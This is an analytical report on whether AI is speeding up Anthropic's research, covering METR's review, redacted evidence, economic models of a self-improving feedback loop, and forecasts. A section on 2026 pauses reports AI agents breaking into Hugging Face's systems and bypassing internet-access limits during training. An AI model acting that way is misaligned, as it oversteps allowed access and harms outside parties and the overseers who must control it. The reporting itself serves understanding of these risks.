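The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Without it, readers can't repeat the calculation that rules out training compute, judge whether 80% is a sensible figure for AI's share, or tell which possible bottlenecks METR considered most serious. They can use the published AECI scores to test the change of slope in different ways, as dprkay did, but they can't determine its cause from the scores alone.

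Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, also called it commercially sensitive. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full, he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what had caused the speed-up would show others how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

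This is a reasonable argument for withholding the details of a training method. It is less convincing for a broad estimate of how much algorithmic progress has accelerated, since competitors might learn little from it about how to achieve the same speedup. Only people who have seen the removed passages can judge how much of each they contained. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

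Even full access to the evidence might not settle the question. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

### Why the public trend looks steady

Anthropic can speed up without changing Epoch's trend for the whole field, because the public frontier is the best score from any company. Suppose one company leads by six points and gains 15 points a year. A rival that speeds up from ten points a year to 20 will need more than a year to catch up, and until then the frontier will keep rising by 15 points a year.

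After METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the public ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The acceleration of 2024 seems to have come mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year, but the slope of their scores roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then caught up. This later change is visible in released models alone, although the data are sparse and noisy.

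nostalgebraist therefore offers a different explanation for METR's result. OpenAI's pace doubled once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, at a time when agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic may have made the same gain a year later. The two companies' similar patterns make this plausible, and METR's own view that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025 leaves room for it. METR also accepts that Anthropic's progress before then may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to a normal pace look like an acceleration.

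OpenAI's recent scores give this explanation some support. OpenAI uses agents heavily but reports only a slight speed-up. If agents alone could double a company's pace, we might expect a larger one, unless most of the gains have yet to reach a released model.

METR's explanation requires the main cause of the faster progress to have changed from other factors to AI between late 2025 and October 2026. That could have happened if the early gains from a new training method faded while agents became more useful. It would be something of a coincidence if the slope stayed about the same throughout, but METR reports signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

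The next year of scores should help distinguish between the two explanations. A late gain from reasoning training would leave Anthropic's scores on a steeper but straight line. If better agents are speeding up the work, the line should keep getting steeper, unless ideas become harder to find at a rate that offsets the speedup. Since Anthropic has caught up with the public frontier, any further acceleration at the company should also begin to show in Epoch's index.

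### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. Brinsa reports that the company's public risk report from August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold.

A confidential version of the report, which METR also read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the leading indicators in the private report that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two", and said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

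In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further than her colleagues' formal review, writing that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the models appeared to have crossed the threshold.

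No existing measurement can distinguish 1.97 from two, and the range of estimates extends well to either side. Whether the factor has reached two also depends on whether it covers the whole acceleration or only the part that AI causes. On METR's central figures, the whole acceleration is about two and the part caused by AI is about 1.7. The public report's sentence was about the effect of AI, so it could have been correct even if Anthropic's total pace had doubled. But a threshold meant as an early warning is of little use if a company waits for certainty before acting on it.

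The dispute also stems from METR's criticism in May of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's argument inadequate. Among other faults, the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

McCandlish replied on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He didn't say whether the company had crossed the threshold. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against the policy and how it would strengthen its safety and security practices.

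## Economic models of the feedback loop

If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it matters whether it could keep rising without more staff and chips. Nobody can observe this directly, because the companies keep adding both. Economists instead model how research responds to better AI, using the best estimates they have.

### Amdahl's law

The simplest model is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

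1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take 100 hours of research in which AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to eight and the other 20 stay the same, so the job takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, 20 hours would remain, so the whole can never be more than five times as fast.

Making AI faster soon stops helping much. If AI does 80% of a 100-hour job, going from ten times as fast to 20 times cuts the total only from 28 hours to 24. Raising AI's share of the work to 95% would help more, cutting the total to 14.5 hours even at the tenfold speed and making the whole job 6.9 times as fast.

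Economists use the term elasticity for the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If AI's part of a 100-hour job takes 80 hours, making AI 1% faster makes the whole job 0.8% faster, an elasticity of 0.8. Once AI is ten times as fast, its part takes only eight of 28 hours, and the elasticity falls to 0.29 because the other 20 hours have become a bottleneck.

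### Following a gain round the loop

Amdahl's law covers a single improvement. Cunningham and colleagues model what happens when an improvement produces better AI, which then contributes to more research. Their simplest version, which comes from the economist Charles Jones, has no AI in it. A fixed staff improves algorithmic efficiency, *A*, by an amount *Ȧ* each year. If efficiency is 100 and the staff add 10, it grows by 10%. At 200, they must add 20 a year to keep up that rate, and more than 20 to exceed it. Progress therefore speeds up only if each 1% rise in *A* raises *Ȧ* by more than 1%.

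In industries from farming to semiconductors, this elasticity is well below one, so those industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Studies of past progress in software and AI algorithms also put it below one.

AI adds a second route. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, the model adds to research effort, and the extra effort finds more improvements. Research effort, *R*, combines human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute. With *C* for capability, and ε(X, Y) for the elasticity of X with respect to Y, the loop sustains itself if

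[ε(Ȧ, R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))] × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the return to research. Its numerator is how strongly extra effort raises the rate of discovery, and its denominator increases with how quickly ideas get harder to find. The second term is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. The third is how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

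The terms multiply because a gain has to pass through all three links each time round the loop. Suppose a lucky discovery raises efficiency by 1% and the product is 0.6. The better model eventually leads to another 0.6% gain, which leads to another 0.36%, and so on, until the total approaches 2.5%. The loop makes the discovery more valuable, but each further gain is smaller than the last. If the product is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and progress keeps speeding up even with the same people and chips.

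### Putting numbers in

For the third term, Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points when it doubles. They assume that more efficient algorithms raise the score as extra compute does. They also treat each ECI point as an equal proportional step in capability, so the third term is 6.5.

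The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so it equals one when both grow equally fast. In the estimates the economists use, efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and chips, so they set the return at ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

They have almost no evidence on the second term, so they work out how large it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

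The economists roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6. On these numbers, the loop doesn't yet sustain itself.

### Where the 9% comes from

Cunningham and colleagues derive the 9% from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear advantage in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and spread the fourfold gain over the 16 ECI points between that model and Opus 4.8. A rise of 9% per point, compounded 16 times, is about fourfold. The calculation uses the score of Opus 4.8, although the survey was about Mythos Preview.

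The economists say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures only people's output, while the condition applies to all research effort, including experiments that AI doesn't make cheaper. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people account for a third of research effort, quadrupling their output multiplies total effort by only about 1.6.

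| Rise in research effort over 16 ECI points | Basis | Product of the three terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Fourfold gain for staff, who make up a third of research effort | 0.2 |
| 2 times | Highest median gain in value in METR's survey of technical workers | 0.3 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's survey at face value | 0.6 |
| 12 times | What the condition requires | 1.0 |

Naam claims that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which would put the product between 0.1 and 0.2. The economists' estimate is 0.6, but their method gives about 0.2, the top of Naam's range, when adjusted for the staff's share of research.

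In Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain. This doesn't meet the condition, because they were judging a newer model, presumably more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A twelvefold gain for staff also translates into a much smaller gain in total research effort.

The estimates of the other terms could be wrong too. One estimate the economists cite puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises from 1 to 2.1, and the fourfold gain gives a product of 1.2, enough for the loop to sustain itself. With the adjustment for staff costs, the product is still only 0.4. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The economists left this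 out because they don't know how much the company spends on it, but including it would lower the estimated return to research.

The 9% figure is also an average, and it may have risen over time. The economists think moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so each recent point may help them more than earlier points did. Under this calibration, a self-sustaining loop looks unlikely so far, but the inputs are too uncertain to rule one out.

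### What a doubled pace would imply

METR's finding that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before may seem to settle the question. But a loop that falls well short of the condition can still double the pace of progress, provided that staff and chips keep growing. If the elasticities stay constant, the model's long-run pace is

1 / (1 − P)

times what it would be without the loop, where P is the product of the three terms. A product of 0.5 doubles the pace and then holds it there. A product of 0.67 triples it. Only at one or above does the pace keep rising without help from outside.

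A lasting doubling caused entirely by AI would therefore mean that research effort rises by about 7.7% per ECI point, half of what the condition requires. METR's central estimates imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to about 6% per point. Both figures are a little below the economists' 9% and well above Naam's range, in which AI would speed up progress by at most about a quarter. If METR is right about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Naam's estimate is probably too low for Anthropic.

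This comparison is rough, partly because Anthropic's index may not use the same scale as Epoch's. The product may be higher than 0.5 if the pace is still rising. It may also be lower, because a sudden improvement in tools can push the pace above its long-run level until ideas become harder to find.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model resembling those used for epidemics. Its "reproduction number" compares how much a gain in capability raises research productivity with how much productivity falls because the next gain is harder to make. When this number is above one, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing the number, and a loop whose number has just passed one may at first look like ordinary progress. A steep benchmark curve is therefore neither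 necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. To detect such a loop, researchers would have to measure how much each model helped build the next over several generations.

Burtsev also accounts for the time a gain takes to lead to a better model. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, an extra gain needs at least about ten months to double, however much research the company does. Halving the cycle to three months would reduce that minimum to about five months.

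### Chips, people and parallel work

The calibration describes the loop at one moment. Any of its links can weaken later if something that AI needs for research becomes scarce.

Experimental compute is the most disputed case. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well more labour can make up for a shortage of chips. They use an elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above one if labour and compute can largely replace each other and below one if research needs both. If labour and compute have equal weight, and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises 30-fold when σ is 2 but not quite twofold when σ is 0.5.

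Whitfill and Wu studied spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. The companies bought so much more compute per employee that σ was estimated at 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace compute. But experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

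Whitfill and Wu can't say which version of their model is right, and their data are poor. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second version, this assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company can run, which is one of the two things they wanted to compare. They warn that the second version's estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

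The data are also limited because nearly all the labour in them was human. Good researchers save compute by choosing experiments carefully. If agents can write experiments but have worse judgement about which to run, they will be poorer substitutes for chips than those researchers were. A shortage of human judgement would then make the shortage of compute worse. Anthropic has suggested that many cheap experiments could make up for weak research taste, but that depends on having the chips to run them.

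Even with enough chips and good judgement, a million agents may struggle to work in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Training runs also contain steps that must be done in order. Agents also have to avoid converging on the same ideas, which happened in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project when people gave them no direction.

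Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the outcome depends on how quickly better tools let more agents work usefully at once. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured this well. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records, but Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain rather than remove the limit on how many can work usefully at once.

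### Data, ceilings and narrow progress

Data could also run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. More careful filtering of pretraining text seems to bring a one-time gain. Data for later training may be easier to keep producing, especially if agents get better at building practice environments.

Some algorithms may help only very large models. In an extreme version, capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until the company gets more compute. There is evidence that past algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, though the economists point out that this may be because companies were planning large runs. A company with a fixed stock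 of chips might look for and find different algorithms.

Individual improvements also have limits. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, agents can make it at most twice as fast. The same limit applies when training has two parts of equal cost and AI can improve only one. Making that part ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further progress on it can never more than double the efficiency of the whole. The economists expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which the loop sustains itself for a while and then stalls on whatever AI can't improve. Programs that rewrite their own code have levelled off in a similar way.

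A METR experiment described in the same paper found diminishing returns in AI research itself. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that human enthusiasts had already improved many times. The first gains were cheap, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. A larger budget for agents therefore won't strengthen the feedback loop much if they can find only the easy improvements.

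Progress could also accelerate only on tasks that a program can check. The loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, which a program can often score, but not AI that is good at medicine, management or choosing a new line of research. In the economists' model, ability on checkable tasks can therefore accelerate while these other abilities grow at their old pace. A capabilities index made mostly of automatically scored tests would show the acceleration but might not show how narrow it was. Advances on easily checked tasks might still spread to other tasks, for example if an agent discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

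### How the loop could still close

The three-term condition leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to build still better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if neither does so alone.

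In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation of other fields led within six years to a singularity, a point at which the equations give infinite growth. Bottlenecks did not prevent this if AI took over further tasks quickly enough, which counts against arguments that treat a bottleneck as permanent. But the six years can't be counted from today, because the simulation assumes complete automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

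Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year. If better models cause all of that growth, and models improve by about 15 ECI points a year, each point raises revenue by about 7%. If spending on training compute rises in proportion, multiplying that 7% by the earlier figure of 6.5 gives nearly 0.5 for the economic loop. Adding the economists' 0.6 brings the total slightly above one.

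That total is almost certainly too high, because revenue also grows as customers adopt existing models, and companies pay for much of their computing with investors' money. If the technological loop is only 0.2 after the adjustment for staff costs, the total is 0.7. The economic loop is also slower, because companies have to build data centres and obtain chips. Still, the two loops together could keep a company accelerating even if better algorithms alone were not enough.

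Competitors can also strengthen each other's loops through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose, in Burtsev's model, that each gain at one company leads to 0.6 of a further gain there and 0.5 of a gain at its rival, and that the rival's gains have the same effect in return. Together, the two companies have a reproduction number of 1.1, although neither could sustain the process alone. Secrecy, such as Anthropic's redactions, reduces this effect.

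A self-sustaining loop might also be much less dramatic than the word "singularity" suggests. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that many models leave out the time it takes to build each generation of AI. A company that needs three months per generation can build only four a year, however much each one improves on the last. Its progress could still grow faster than exponentially, but it could reach infinity in finite time only if the time per generation kept shrinking toward zero. If generations took three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on, infinitely many would fit into six months. Training runs can't become arbitrarily short, so the paper predicts that the most explosive period will end when companies can no longer shorten the cycle.

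The same paper criticises Davidson and colleagues for measuring progress as if AI gets cheaper to run but no more intelligent. Their model describes an explosion in the number of AI systems doing research at a given level of ability. According to the paper, this is a lower bound, because companies could also make those systems more intelligent.

### The 2026 pauses

None of these economic models includes a decision to stop. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would suspend other training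 and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

The direct effect of a short pause is small. At 15 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress would mean losing about 0.6 of a point, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In Burtsev's model, a pause slows progress temporarily but does not weaken the loop. Permanent safeguards could have a larger effect. If people have to review more of what agents do, less of each gain reaches the next model, and the reproduction number falls.

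Pauses might also become more frequent as agents become more capable of causing damage. Greater capability would then add less to research effort than the models assume, because the agents would be unavailable to companies more often.

Local opposition can also slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues report that it helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic has called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors. A voluntary pause is a much less dependable limit than a shortage of chips, because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors.

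### What fast and slow forecasters assume

People who expect a rapid acceleration tend to treat agents as additional researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that agents will expand the effective workforce of each leading company from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. For progress to speed up nearly as much, labour would have to substitute easily for compute, and huge numbers of agents would have to work well in parallel. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate supports easy substitution, but their second contradicts it. There is hardly any evidence on how well so many agents work in parallel.

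In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such full automation of AI development would not by itself make the feedback loop self-sustaining.

Forecasters who expect slower progress give more weight to bottlenecks. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute (training compute combined with algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. Both forecasts came before the apparent acceleration at Anthropic. Even a threefold increase in the growth rate would correspond to a product of only 0.67 in the economists' model. In spring 2026, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

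Other forecasters expect large changes even without a fast feedback loop in software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that other feedback loops could make society change ten or even 100 times as fast, over five to 20 years instead of a few months. In that case, the economic loop would matter more than the return to AI research.

Better data on how companies do research could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the amounts of labour and computing power that research teams receive, which would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If they said that twice as many researchers would achieve little without more computing power, that would be strong evidence against forecasts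 based on the number of agents.
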